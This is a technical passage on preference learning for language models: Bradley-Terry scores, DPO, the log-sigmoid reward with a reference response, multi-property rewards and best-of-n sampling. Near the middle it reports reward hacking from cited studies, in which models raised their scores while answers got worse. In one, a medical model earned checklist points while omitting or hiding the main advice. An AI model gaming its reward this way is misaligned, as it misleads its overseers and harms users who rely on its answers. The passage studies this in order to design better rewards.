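The trained model is then a product of the base model and the annotator's distribution. With β = 1, its probabilities are 0.286, 0.429 and 0.286, while the annotator's are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

But perhaps the annotator takes the base model's fluency for granted and expresses only how much more or less common each response should become. In that case, 0.286, 0.429 and 0.286 are the annotator's own distribution, and DPO has recovered it exactly. The comparisons and the trained model are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them whether training succeeded.

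### Should a model reproduce the choice distribution?

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that a model's probabilities should equal the choice distribution, at least for questions without a single correct answer. They call such a model *preference matching*. If 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer another, a model trained only to maximise the score would always give the first. A restaurant chain that asked such a score-maximising model whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish would learn which was more popular, but not whether the split was 51 to 49 or 90 to 10.

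The restriction to questions of taste is important. If annotators prefer the correct answer to an arithmetic problem 90% of the time, a model that matches them will give a wrong answer 10% of the time.

An entropy bonus achieves matching. Suppose training maximises the average of r(y) − log π(y) over responses drawn from π. The average of −log π(y) is the entropy of π, which is larger when the model spreads its probability more widely. Writing p for the choice distribution and Z for the sum of exp(r), so that r = log p + log Z, the objective becomes

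E[r(y) − log π(y)] = log Z − KL(π ‖ p)

which is largest when π = p.

Xiao and colleagues also prove that this is essentially the only bonus that works. Suppose training maximises the average of r(y) + R(π(y)) for some unknown function R. At the maximum, with a multiplier λ for the constraint that probabilities sum to 1,

r(y) + R(π(y)) + π(y) · R'(π(y)) + λ = 0

If the solution is the choice distribution, r(y) equals log π(y) plus a constant. The derivative of π · R(π) must therefore be −log π plus a constant, and integrating gives

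R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

The last two terms don't affect training. The average of C₂/π(y) is C₂ times the number of responses, whatever π is. This leaves the entropy, with a weight of exactly 1.

The standard KL penalty has a different form, −β log π(y) + β log π0(y). Even with β = 1, it favours responses the base model already tends to write. Training with this penalty produces the choice distribution for every judge only if β = 1 and the base model is uniform.

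With β = 1, the trained model's odds between two responses are the base model's odds multiplied by the judge's, so extreme base odds can outweigh the judge's. If the base odds are 1,000 to 1 for a response that the judge prefers only 10% of the time, the trained model still favours it by 111 to 1. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case *preference collapse*. They suspect that differences in length are one cause, because the probability of a text shrinks with every token. Replacing KL with another f-divergence doesn't help, because the solution still contains π0 as a factor.

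*Beyond RLHF* points out that changing β doesn't solve the problem either. A fixed β keeps the model tied to the base model however much data the developer collects. If β shrinks towards zero, the model converges on the top-scoring response. At β = 0.1, it writes A 99.7% of the time.

*Beyond RLHF* proves that when an entropy term of weight γ replaces the KL penalty, the KL divergence from the ideal model to the trained one falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that the ideal model is one of a finite set of candidates and that the compared responses cover those the ideal model would generate.

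This guarantee is weak for long texts because its constant grows exponentially with the largest possible gap between a response's log-probability and the average. If that gap is 50, which is modest for texts of several hundred tokens, the constant could be around 10²¹. The proof also omits the KL penalty, which the practical version keeps. With both terms, the solution is proportional to (π0^β · exp(r))^(1/(β+γ)). If β and γ are both 1/2, A, B and C have probabilities 0.44, 0.38 and 0.18, which match neither the choice distribution nor the tilted one.

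### Infinitely many strings

So far the sum of exp(r) has had three terms, but a language model has infinitely many possible responses because they include every finite string of tokens. If every score is at least some minimum m, every term is at least exp(m), so the sum is infinite and the choice distribution doesn't exist.

Reward models typically compute the score as a linear function of normalised activations, which keeps it within fixed limits.

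The sum of exp(score) over all responses can be finite if scores fall fast enough with length. Suppose every response scores −c times its number of tokens. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vⁿ responses of length n, so the sum is finite only if c is greater than log V. For V = 100,000, the score must fall by more than about 11.5 per token. The judge would then have to prefer any response to one that is a single token longer, at odds of more than 100,000 to 1.

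*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), a set of course notes, explains that no simple necessary and sufficient condition is available for the sum of scores in general to be finite, and that under certain assumptions whether it is finite is undecidable. Even when the sum is finite, there is no general algorithm for computing it.

A length limit makes the sum finite but doesn't make the resulting probabilities sensible. If all scores are equal and V = 100,000, 99.999% of the probability goes to strings of the maximum length, almost all of which are gibberish.

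Even with realistic scores, normalising over all possible responses gives a good answer almost no probability. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ strings of 100 tokens, so one good answer would need to score about 1,151 points above typical gibberish to have as much probability as all of it together. A lead of 10 points already wins 99.995% of comparisons. A reward model can't learn the difference between a lead of 20 and a lead of 1,151 from pairwise labels, because the better text wins practically every time in both cases.

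Xiao and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried pure preference matching on language models and got unreadable text. They therefore apply the entropy bonus only to responses whose probability under the base model is above a threshold, and use the KL penalty for the rest. Among the responses above the threshold, the trained model's odds still match the judge's.

The threshold can exclude good responses as well as gibberish. If it is 0.2 in the example, A falls below it because the base model writes A only 10% of the time. The weights become 0.6 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C, so A, the judge's favourite, gets a probability of 0.13. The threshold would also have to be very small for whole texts, because probabilities sum to 1 and so at most ten responses can have a probability of 0.1 or higher.

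The tilted distribution deals with the infinite sum by weighting every response by the base model. If no score exceeds M, then

Z(x) = Σ π0(y | x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) ≤ exp(M/β)

because the base model's probabilities sum to at most 1. Gibberish gets little weight, even though there is so much of it, because the base model almost never writes it. Z is also an average over responses from the base model, so a developer can estimate it by sampling. The estimate can be poor if a rare response has a very high score.

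Without an upper limit on scores, the sum over all responses can be infinite. Suppose the base model stops with probability 1% after each token, and the score rises by 0.02β per token. The total weight of responses of a given length then grows by a factor of 0.99 × e^0.02 ≈ 1.01 with each extra token, so the sum over all lengths is infinite.

*Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (2020) reweights a fixed language model by an exponentiated score to bring it closer to human text, so the method isn't specific to preferences. When the model generates exactly 40 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,096, the normalising sum is finite but has about 10¹⁸⁸ terms.

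### Duplicates and paraphrases

Duplicates can distort normalised scores even in a short list of sensible responses. Adding an exact duplicate of A to the example, also with strength 6, raises the total strength to 16. The two copies have 12 of it, so the combined normalised score for their shared answer rises from 0.6 to 0.75, while B's falls from 0.3 to about 0.19.

A judge who sees that the copies are identical would presumably still choose that answer 60% of the time. The odds of each copy against B would then fall from 2:1 to 1:1, which violates Luce's axiom. The violation would not show up in the pairwise data, because each copy beats B with probability 2/3 and beats the other copy half the time, as Bradley-Terry predicts.

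In text, paraphrases act as duplicates. If there are ten ways to phrase B, each with strength 3, then together they get 30/37 of the probability, or 81%, and A gets 16%. An answer can therefore gain probability just by having many wordings.

This weakens the case for preference matching on free text. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, a user asks for a drink suggestion and might hear "I would suggest coffee" or "I would suggest tea". If people prefer coffee to tea 70% of the time, a model that matches preferences between individual sentences suggests coffee 70% of the time only if the two drinks have the same number of phrasings.

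The tilted distribution can avoid the problem, but only if the base model gives an answer the same total probability however many wordings it has. For example, if the base model splits its probability of 0.1 for A equally between the two copies, their combined weight is 0.05 × 6 + 0.05 × 6 = 0.6, as before, and the answer keeps its share of 2/7.

### Length

Luce's rule also has an odd consequence when p* is a language model. Suppose an annotator's implicit distribution gives 99% of its probability to 10³⁰ texts of 30 tokens and 1% to 10⁵ texts of 5 tokens, spread evenly within each group. Each long text then has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, and each short one has 10⁻⁷.

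Under Luce's rule, this annotator prefers a short text to a long one with odds of about 10²³ to 1, even though nearly all samples from the annotator's own distribution are long. Dumoulin and colleagues call this *length bias* and consider it unrealistic. People shouldn't prefer a short answer merely because fewer short answers are possible, and real preference data show a slight tendency to prefer longer ones.

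The paper's proposed fix compares responses by their average probability per token, replacing p*(y) with p*(y)^(1/|y|), where |y| is the number of tokens. In the example, the long text gets 0.1 and the short one about 0.04, so the annotator prefers the long text 72% of the time. This rule is a member of the paper's wider family, with f = 1/|y| and g = 0, so training can still recover p* if the model uses the same rule.

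The repair makes recovery more fragile when a separate reward model supplies the scores. The score is now log p*(y)/|y| plus a constant, so recovering p* means multiplying by the length:

p*(y) = exp(|y| · (r(y) + C))

The constant C no longer cancels, so one has to find the value that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Errors in the scores are also magnified. If the score of a 200-token answer is too high by 0.1, the estimate of its probability is too high by a factor of e²⁰, or almost 500 million, before any adjustment of C. The rule removes one implausible prediction, but that isn't enough to establish it, and there is no independent evidence here that annotators compare probabilities per token.

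### Winners, losers and density ratios

Treating exp(r) as an unnormalised distribution assumes that an annotator chose between two given responses. Some datasets are made differently, for example by having one system write good responses and another write bad ones. If the winner and the loser are independent given the prompt, the factorisation of Pukdee and colleagues makes exp(r) proportional to p₊/p₋, the ratio of the winners' distribution to the losers'. Normalising this ratio gives the winners' distribution only if the losers' distribution is uniform.

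Otherwise, the result can be badly misleading. Suppose losers come from a system that writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and winners from one with probabilities of about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The ratios of winner probability to loser probability are again in the proportion 6 : 3 : 1, so normalising the strengths gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which is the distribution of the losers.

More generally, we get the same win probabilities if we draw losers from any distribution μ that gives every response some probability, and winners in proportion to μ · exp(r). The winners follow the choice distribution if μ is uniform, and the tilted distribution with β = 1 if μ = π0. The comparisons alone give no reason to prefer either distribution.

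Under ordinary labelling, the winners follow another distribution. If the two responses in each pair are drawn uniformly and independently from A, B and C, the judge picks A, B and C as the winner with probabilities of about 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. This is flatter than the choice distribution because a weak response sometimes wins when it is paired with another weak one.

Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025), in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, work out how to undo this flattening for continuous quantities. Their typical case is an expert who is asked which of two settings of a learning algorithm is likely to work better. The aim is to recover the expert's belief as a probability density p. The expert prefers z to z' with probability

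w(z, z') = σ( (log p(z) − log p(z')) / s )

where s is the level of noise in the expert's choices. If the two candidates are uniform, the density of winners p_w(z) is proportional to the average of w(z, z') over z'. The gradient of w with respect to z is w(1 − w) · ∇log p(z)/s, so

∇log p(z) = τ(z) · ∇log p_w(z), where τ(z) = s · E[w] / E[w(1 − w)]

and both averages are over z'. The gradients of the two log-densities therefore always point in the same direction, and τ gives the ratio of their lengths. (The "score" in the paper's title refers to such a gradient, not a Bradley-Terry score.) Since w(1 − w) is smaller than w, τ is always larger than s. With s = 1, the expert's density is therefore steeper than the density of winners everywhere. The correction is largest where z beats almost everything, because w(1 − w) is then close to zero.

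Mikkola and colleagues use this relation to estimate a density by learning the distribution of winners and scaling its gradient by an estimate of τ. For candidates that are not uniformly distributed, they transform the space to make them uniform, which requires knowing the distribution the candidates came from.

The theorem also requires a known noise level. 1/s plays the role of γ in the power rule, so doubling s and squaring the density (then renormalising) leaves every choice probability unchanged. The theorem applies to a bounded continuous space, where a uniform distribution exists and densities have gradients. Densities over strings of tokens have no gradients, so the result doesn't apply to them directly.

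## Beating a named reference response

A Bradley-Terry probability needs an opponent, so one way to get a probability for a single response is to name the opponent in advance. Wang and colleagues choose a *reference response* y_ref for each prompt and call a response good if a judge would prefer it to y_ref. Writing r_ref(x) for the reference's own score, the probability that y is good is

p(G = 1 | x, y) = σ(r(x,y) − r_ref(x))

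In the running example with C as the reference, the probability of beating the reference is 6/7 for A, 3/4 for B and 1/2 for C, since a judge comparing C with itself can only pick at random. Adding a duplicate of A to the list wouldn't change any of these probabilities.

The unknown shift c(x) cancels from the probability of beating the reference, because it adds the same amount to every response's score for the prompt, including the reference's. Unlike σ(r), this probability is the same whether the strengths are 60, 30 and 10 or 6, 3 and 1.

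Wang and colleagues also describe a good response more loosely, as one that scores higher than the reference. Under that definition, A and B would be good with probability 1 and C with probability 0. Their derivation needs the definition in which a judge's verdict is uncertain.

P(y ≻ y_ref) is an ordinary pairwise win probability, which a developer could measure without Bradley-Terry by showing many judges the same pair. Bradley-Terry scores are useful because they predict the result for responses that nobody has compared with the reference. But if Bradley-Terry is false, the choice of reference can change how responses rank. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 0.8. With C as the reference, B is good with probability 0.8 and A with probability 0.2, so B ranks above A. With A as the reference, C is good with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2,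 so B ranks below A, which has probability 0.5 against itself. If Bradley-Terry holds, every reference puts the responses in the same order because σ is increasing.

### The distribution of good responses

Bayes' rule turns these event probabilities into a distribution over responses:

p(y | x, G = 1) = π0(y | x) · σ(r(x,y) − r_ref(x)) / p(G = 1 | x)

With C as the reference, about 61 of 100 draws from the base model beat it: 8.6 of A, 22.5 of B and 30 of C. Their shares of the winning draws are 0.140, 0.368 and 0.491. With A as the reference, only 24 draws beat it, and the shares are 0.212, 0.424 and 0.364. Changing the reference from C to A changes the most common winning response from C to B, although the judge and the base model stay the same.

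The normalising constant p(G = 1 | x) is the fraction of base-model draws that beat the reference. It can't exceed 1, so this distribution exists even when there are infinitely many responses and the scores have no upper limit. A developer can also sample from it exactly by drawing from the base model and keeping each draw with probability σ(r − r_ref). This takes about 1.6 draws per kept response when C is the reference and 4.2 when A is.

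A better reference moves the result towards the tilted distribution with β = 1. To prove this, write s for a response's strength and s_ref for the reference's. The probability of beating the reference is s/(s + s_ref). Multiplying every weight by s_ref doesn't change the shares, and it gives

π0(y | x) · s / (1 + s/s_ref)

As s_ref grows, the denominator approaches 1 and the response's weight rises towards π0(y | x) · s, its weight in the tilted distribution. If the sum of these limiting weights is finite, the shares converge too. When the reference is at least 100 times as strong as every response, each share is within 1% of its limit. As s_ref shrinks towards zero, every response becomes almost certain to beat the reference, so the distribution approaches the base model.

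| Strength of the reference | A | B | C | Draws that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (response C) | 0.140 | 0.368 | 0.491 | 61% |
| 3 (response B) | 0.182 | 0.409 | 0.409 | 37% |
| 6 (response A) | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.364 | 24% |
| 60 | 0.274 | 0.430 | 0.296 | 3.3% |
| 600 | 0.284 | 0.429 | 0.287 | 0.35% |
| Limit: tilted distribution | 0.286 | 0.429 | 0.286 | 0% |

So standard preference training with β = 1 amounts to conditioning on a response beating an opponent that almost no response beats. In this limit, the approval rates approach zero while their ratios stay finite and nonzero.

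### The matching training reward

Wang and colleagues adjust the strength of selection by raising the event probability to a power, so that the target is proportional to π0(y | x) · p(G = 1 | x, y)^(1/β). When 1/β is a whole number, it is the number of independent comparisons in which a response must beat the reference. With β = 1/2, for example, the response must win two.

Training with a reward u and a KL penalty has its optimum at π0 · exp(u/β), normalised. For this to equal the target, u must be the log of the event probability, up to a constant for each prompt:

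u(x,y) = log σ(r(x,y) − r_ref(x))

This is the *log-sigmoid-centred transformation*. Subtracting the reference score without taking the log-sigmoid would leave the optimum unchanged.

The slope of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), the probability that the reference wins. The transformed reward therefore rises almost as fast as the raw score when the response is far below the reference, where the slope is close to 1, and barely rises once the response is far above it.

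Wang and colleagues give the example of two responses that beat the reference with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999. With β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the probability of the better response, relative to the other, by the ratio of their odds, 999/99, or about 10. Training on transformed scores multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. A smaller β increases both factors. In their helpfulness experiments with transformed scores, β ranged from about 0.02 to 0.14, which gives factors between 1.07 and 1.56 at the exact optimum. The runs on raw scores used β from about 0.09 to 0.29, which gives factors of at least 3,000.

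They argue that a person would see little difference between two such responses if the reference is already good. But under Bradley-Terry, the response with odds of 999 should beat the one with odds of 99 about 91% of the time. Ignoring this preference therefore needs another justification. Perhaps the improvement is clear but not worth much, or the reward model isn't accurate enough to distinguish 0.99 from 0.999.

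*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence for the second reason. It compared σ(r − r_ref) with the win rates that a separate language-model judge reported during training. The two agreed at first but diverged once σ(r − r_ref) passed about 0.8. The reward model picked the preferred response in only about 70% of test pairs. A more accurate one might keep agreeing with the judge at higher values, but a value of 0.999 from a model like this one is not a measured probability.

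Fu and colleagues keep the reference but drop the logarithm, using σ(r − r_ref) as the reward. Training then maximises the average chance of beating the reference, minus the KL penalty. This isn't the same as sampling from the responses that beat the reference. In the example with C as the reference and β = 1, the optimal probabilities are 0.127, 0.342 and 0.532, which are closer to the base model than before.

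The two rewards differ most for bad responses. Raising a response's chance of beating the reference from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 2.3 to the logarithm but only 0.009 to the probability. A developer who wants to improve the worst answers therefore has a reason to prefer the logarithm. But Fu and colleagues report that this log-sigmoid reward did not prevent *reward hacking* in their setting, meaning that the model kept raising its score while its answers got worse.

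The best transformation also depends on how people use the trained model. *InfAlign* (2024) found that a logarithm of calibrated scores suits the ordinary win rate but is suboptimal if the system generates four responses and returns the best. Conditioning on "good" describes a single draw, so there is no reason to expect it to be ideal for other procedures.

### Good on every property

Developers often want a response to be both helpful and harmless, and train a separate score for each. Let G₁, …, Gₙ be the events that a response beats the reference on each property. If the verdicts are independent for a given prompt and response, the probability that all of them are favourable is the product of the separate probabilities, and the matching reward is a sum:

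u(x,y) = Σ log σ(rᵢ(x,y) − rᵢ_ref(x))

Adding raw scores gives a different result. Suppose one response beats the references on two properties with probabilities 0.9 and 0.9, and another with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. The product of the odds is 81 for both responses (9 × 9 and 9/11 × 99), so their raw scores have the same sum. But their chances of being good on both properties are 0.81 and about 0.45, so with β = 1 the transformed reward favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

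Recent work on checklists supports the worry about raw sums. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions. A judge model checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was a weighted sum of the criteria met. The model's score on this kind of checklist rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on doctor-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model had learned to gain easy points, for example by naming relevant items, while making the main advice hard to find or omitting it.

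When the researchers grouped the same criteria so that a group counted only if all its criteria were met, the model recovered about a third of what it had lost. With a fuller version, in which each group also had a condition that cancelled the group's credit, the model scored 36.8 on the doctors' criteria, still well below the untrained model. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise finds that fixed weighted sums can steer training towards the easier properties even if each reward is meaningful, and proposes a "soft conjunction" instead.

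Neither result tests the log-sigmoid formula. The medical checklist used yes-or-no verdicts, not Bradley-Terry scores, and still added its group scores together. Multiplying probabilities also creates a different incentive from adding their logarithms. Improving one criterion barely raises a product if another criterion in the group is sure to fail. With a sum of logarithms, the gain from a small increase in pᵢ is proportional to 1/pᵢ, whatever the other probabilities are.

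### Are the verdicts independent?

Separate scores can't show how verdicts on different properties are correlated, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. If a response is good on one property with probability p and on another with probability q, the probability that it is good on both can be anything from max(0, p + q − 1) to min(p, q).

In their example, the independence assumption hardly matters. The balanced response is good on both properties with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, and the unbalanced one with a probability between 0.44 and 0.45, so the balanced one is better under any dependence. With less extreme probabilities, dependence can change which response is better. For example, a response with probabilities 0.6 and 0.6 is worse than one with 0.8 and 0.5 under independence (0.36 against 0.40), but better if the favourable verdicts overlap as much as possible (0.6 against 0.5).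 The uncertainty also grows with the number of properties. For ten properties at 0.9 each, the probability that a response is good on all of them is 0.35 under independence, but the true value could be anything from 0 to 0.9.

Approvals of two properties can be correlated across judges just because some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose half the judges approve each property with probability 0.9, half approve each with probability 0.1, and each judge decides on the two properties independently. Each property has an overall approval rate of 0.5, so the joint approval rate would be 0.25 if approvals were independent across all judges. The actual rate is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41.

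Language-model judges could plausibly differ this much in strictness. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve of them grade 977 Portuguese essays, and the average grades of the strictest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale.

Sunkavalli also looked for a halo effect, in which a judge's general impression influences the grades for separate properties. After a statistical model accounted for each essay's overall quality and each judge's strictness, the unexplained parts of a judge's grades on the five properties still had an average correlation of 0.26. Some of this could reflect real features of the essays that the model missed. But when six cheaper judges graded each property in a separate call, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16 on the same essays, so grading the properties together must have caused much of it. Trained human graders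 also showed a halo effect, though its estimated size varied greatly with the method used.

An older result is more extreme. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), GPT-4's grades for coherence and consistency correlated at 0.979 when it gave both in one prompt, compared with 0.315 for human grades. A correlation across texts doesn't by itself violate the assumption, which concerns verdicts on one fixed text, because some texts are better in both respects. But the human figure suggests that such differences between texts explain only a small part of GPT-4's correlation.

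Judging several criteria together can change their separate probabilities. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared verdicts on medical conversations, with up to ten criteria each, when the criteria were judged in separate calls and in a joint call. For the judge Qwen3-32B, the two methods agreed on 89% of individual verdicts, but the whole set of verdicts matched for only 36% of conversations. Random variation doesn't explain the difference, because repeated runs of the same judge agreed at least 98% of the time.

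Separate calls, or separate reward models like those of Wang and colleagues, remove these interactions but not the dependence that comes from some judges being stricter than others. The sum of log-sigmoids is therefore a reasonable way to penalise a serious weakness, but its exponential is the probability that a response is good on every property only if independence holds.

### Choosing the reference

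The developer decides what counts as good by choosing the reference. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, where a refusal would be too easy to beat, they drew 64 responses per prompt from the base model and aimed for a reference at the 85th percentile of their scores. They recommend a good but achievable reference. If the reference scores too low, the reward flattens while answers are still poor, and if it scores too high, the transformation has almost no effect.

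When there are several properties, their references also act as weights. A lower reference for harmlessness makes that property easier to satisfy and shifts training effort towards helpfulness. Because each property can have its own reference, there may be no response that beats all of them comfortably. This could happen with helpfulness and harmlessness, since their scores tended to move in opposite directions in the base model's responses.

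A percentile needn't be the score of any response. Wang and colleagues trained one network to predict the mean score for a prompt and another to predict the standard deviation, then calculated the percentile as if scores followed a bell curve. In the running example, the response at the 85th percentile of the base model is B, which scores 1.10, but the bell-curve formula gives 1.18, which no response scores. The shift c(x) still cancels, because it raises the mean by c(x) and doesn't change the standard deviation. But σ(r − r_ref) is now the predicted chance of beating an imaginary response, so no judge can check it directly. Using the sampled response closest to the percentile would avoid this.

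A percentile also depends on how good the other responses are. If all 64 responses to a hard question are wrong, the reference is wrong too, and the best wrong answers count as good.

Even a real response can be a poor reference for practical reasons. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) ranked 22 language models by comparing their answers with those of a single reference model, using each of the 22 as the reference in turn. With one judge, the rank correlation with the ranking from all pairwise comparisons was 0.96 for the best reference, a mid-ranking model, and 0.82 for the worst, the strongest model. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, the strongest model beat every other model, so those prompts couldn't separate the others. The choice of reference mattered about as much as the choice of judge. The study ranked models, not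 individual responses, but very strong references in the table above have the same problem. At a strength of 600, even A would win only about one comparison in a hundred, so estimating its probability would take many labels.

### Better than the reference or acceptable?

Beating a reference and being acceptable are different events. A judge may consider a completely harmless answer exactly as harmless as a refusal. The answer then has a 1/2 chance of beating the refusal, even though nobody objects to it. An answer may also beat a nonsensical reference almost every time and still be useless.

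Rho and Lee let their annotators reject every response, which leads to the same formula, with the score of rejection in place of r_ref(x). Economists have long used such an "outside option" in models of choice. *Decision Conflict, Choice Deferral and Power Logit* (2020) describes it as having no attributes and a value that the analyst can't observe. A reference response is easier to inspect than a rejection threshold because anyone can read it and see what the standard is, but the threshold comes from people's own decisions about what is good enough.

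A developer can use good/bad labels to check whether the probability of approval could equal the probability of beating some reference. If it did, the odds of approval would be s/s_ref, where s_ref is the reference's strength, so in the running example they would be in the proportion 6 : 3 : 1. The acceptance rates in the earlier example with a rejection option fit this pattern. The second judge introduced earlier approved of A, B and C with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, which give odds of 9, 1.5 and about 0.43, or 21 : 3.5 : 1. No reference can produce these odds, so for that judge σ(r − r_ref) would be a valid probability of winning a comparison but the wrong probability of approval.

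## Beating a random opponent

Instead of naming one opponent, a developer can draw it at random. Let μ be the distribution that the opponents for a prompt come from. The *average win probability* of a response is

w(y) = Σ μ(y') · P(y ≻ y'), summing over all responses y'

where a response that meets an identical copy of itself wins half the time. Voting theorists call w(y) the *Borda score*, after the 18th-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda.

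This is the probability that the judge prefers y to an opponent drawn from μ. It exists for any judge, including one with cyclic preferences. Its definition uses no scores, so the unknown shift c(x) doesn't affect it. It is also well defined when there are infinitely many responses, because μ sums to 1.

If the base model supplies the opponents in the running example, A's average win probability is 0.1 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.6 × 6/7 ≈ 0.764. B's is 0.633 and C's is 0.389. These sum to about 1.79 rather than 1, so a model can't sample from them directly.

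### The winner of two draws

Multiplying w(y) by 2μ(y) does give a distribution over responses. Draw two responses independently from μ and let the judge pick one. The first draw is y and wins with probability μ(y) · w(y), and the same is true of the second, so the winner is y with probability

2 · μ(y) · w(y)

These probabilities sum to 1 because every comparison has exactly one winner. The average of w over μ is therefore always 1/2, however good or bad the responses are. In the example, the winner is A with probability 0.153, B with probability 0.380 and C with probability 0.467.

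Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, point out that a developer who fine-tunes a model on the preferred response from each pair is training it towards this winner distribution. They also prove how much better it is than μ. For a single prompt, a draw from the winner distribution beats a fresh draw from μ with probability

Σ 2μ(y) · w(y)² = 1/2 + 2 · Var(w)

where Var(w) is the variance of w under μ. The equality holds because w has mean 1/2. In the example the variance is about 0.020, so the winner beats a fresh draw only 54% of the time. If the base model's responses are all about equally good, picking winners gains almost nothing.

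Picking the better of two draws also can't raise the win rate against a fresh draw above 2/3. Suppose the judge compares each pair among three draws, and one of the three is chosen at random as the fresh draw. If the results don't form a cycle, one draw beats both of the others. The winner of the other two then beats the fresh draw unless the fresh draw is the one that beats both, so it wins in two cases out of three. If the results do form a cycle, the winner always loses to the fresh draw. The win rate is therefore 2/3 times the probability that there is no cycle.

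### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of n draws from the base model, selects more strongly for high scores. Let F(y) be the share of base-model draws that score no higher than y, and F₋(y) the share that score strictly lower. All n draws score no higher than y with probability F(y)ⁿ, and all score strictly lower with probability F₋(y)ⁿ. If no two different responses have the same score, best-of-n sampling therefore returns y with probability F(y)ⁿ − F₋(y)ⁿ.

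| Distribution | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| Judge's pick from two draws | 0.153 | 0.380 | 0.467 |
| Best of 2 by score | 0.190 | 0.450 | 0.360 |
| Best of 4 by score | 0.344 | 0.527 | 0.130 |
| Best of 16 by score | 0.815 | 0.185 | 0.0003 |

Best-of-2 is the distribution of winners when the judge always prefers the higher-scoring response. The judge in the example sometimes prefers the lower-scoring one, so the winner distribution in the second row is closer to the base model than best-of-2 in the third row.

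Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Squaring every strength would change the tilted distribution but leave the last three rows unchanged. A developer who trusts a reward model's ranking but not the size of the gaps between its scores therefore has a reason to prefer best-of-n.

For long texts, where two draws are almost never identical, the best of n draws from the base model outscores a fresh draw with probability n/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to have the highest score. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model is log n − (n − 1)/n. With n = 4, the win rate is 0.80 and the divergence is 0.64. With n = 16, they are 0.94 and 1.84. Zhang and Ranganath cite a finding that this trade-off between win rate and divergence is close to that of standard preference training.

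The best of 4 outscores a fresh draw with probability 0.80, but a judge doesn't always prefer the higher-scoring response. In the three-response example, the judge prefers the best of 4 to a fresh draw only 65% of the time, partly because the two are often the same response.

### When the choice of opponents changes the ranking

Under Bradley-Terry, every opponent distribution puts the responses in the same order. The average win probability is then

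w(y) = Σ μ(y') · σ(r(y) − r(y'))

and each term rises with r(y), so the response with the higher score always has the higher w. The values still depend on μ. Against uniform opponents, A's average win probability is 0.675 instead of 0.764.

Without Bradley-Terry, the order can change. Suppose a judge prefers A to B and A to C, each with probability 0.6, and B to C with probability 0.9. Against uniform opponents, B leads A by 0.600 to 0.567. If μ gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, A leads by 0.555 to 0.495. In general,

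w(A) − w(B) = 0.1 − 0.4 · μ(C)

so A ranks first whenever C makes up less than a quarter of the opponents. As in the earlier example of limited attention, B's lead comes entirely from beating C by a wide margin.

Developers may collect new comparisons during training, using the model's own responses as opponents. As the model improves, it writes C less often, so the ranking of A and B can flip even if the judge's preferences stay the same.

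### What a Bradley-Terry fit measures

Average win probabilities also explain what Bradley-Terry training recovers when the model is false. Halpern and colleagues state a theorem that the fitted scores rank responses by their average win probability w if both responses in each pair are drawn independently from μ, the number of labels is unlimited, and each response's score can take any value.

The proof takes the derivative of the loss with respect to one score. Writing z for the opponent,

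∂L/∂r(y) = μ(y) · Σ μ(z) · [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)]

At the minimum this is zero, so

w(y) = Σ μ(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z))

The fitted model therefore reproduces every response's average win probability exactly, even if its win probability for every pair is wrong. The right side of the equation increases with r(y), so a response with a higher w also has a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Zermelo's 1929 paper, which assumed that the Bradley-Terry model was true.

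Developers often add a penalty on large scores. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that with this penalty the observed average win rate equals the fitted average win rate plus a positive multiple of the score, so the scores still rank responses in the same order as w.

Pukdee and colleagues describe the same fit as a projection. Up to a constant and a positive factor, the training loss is the average, over the pairs in the data, of

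KL( P(y ≻ y') ‖ σ(r(y) − r(y')) )

which measures how far the fitted probability for a pair is from the true one. Training finds the Bradley-Terry model with the smallest average divergence, weighting each pair by how often the data compare it. If a Bradley-Terry model fits exactly, the weights don't matter, because every divergence can be zero. Otherwise, they decide which errors the fit accepts. For the judge above, the two opponent distributions give these fits:

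| | A over B | A over C | B over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Fit, uniform opponents | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Fit, opponents 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

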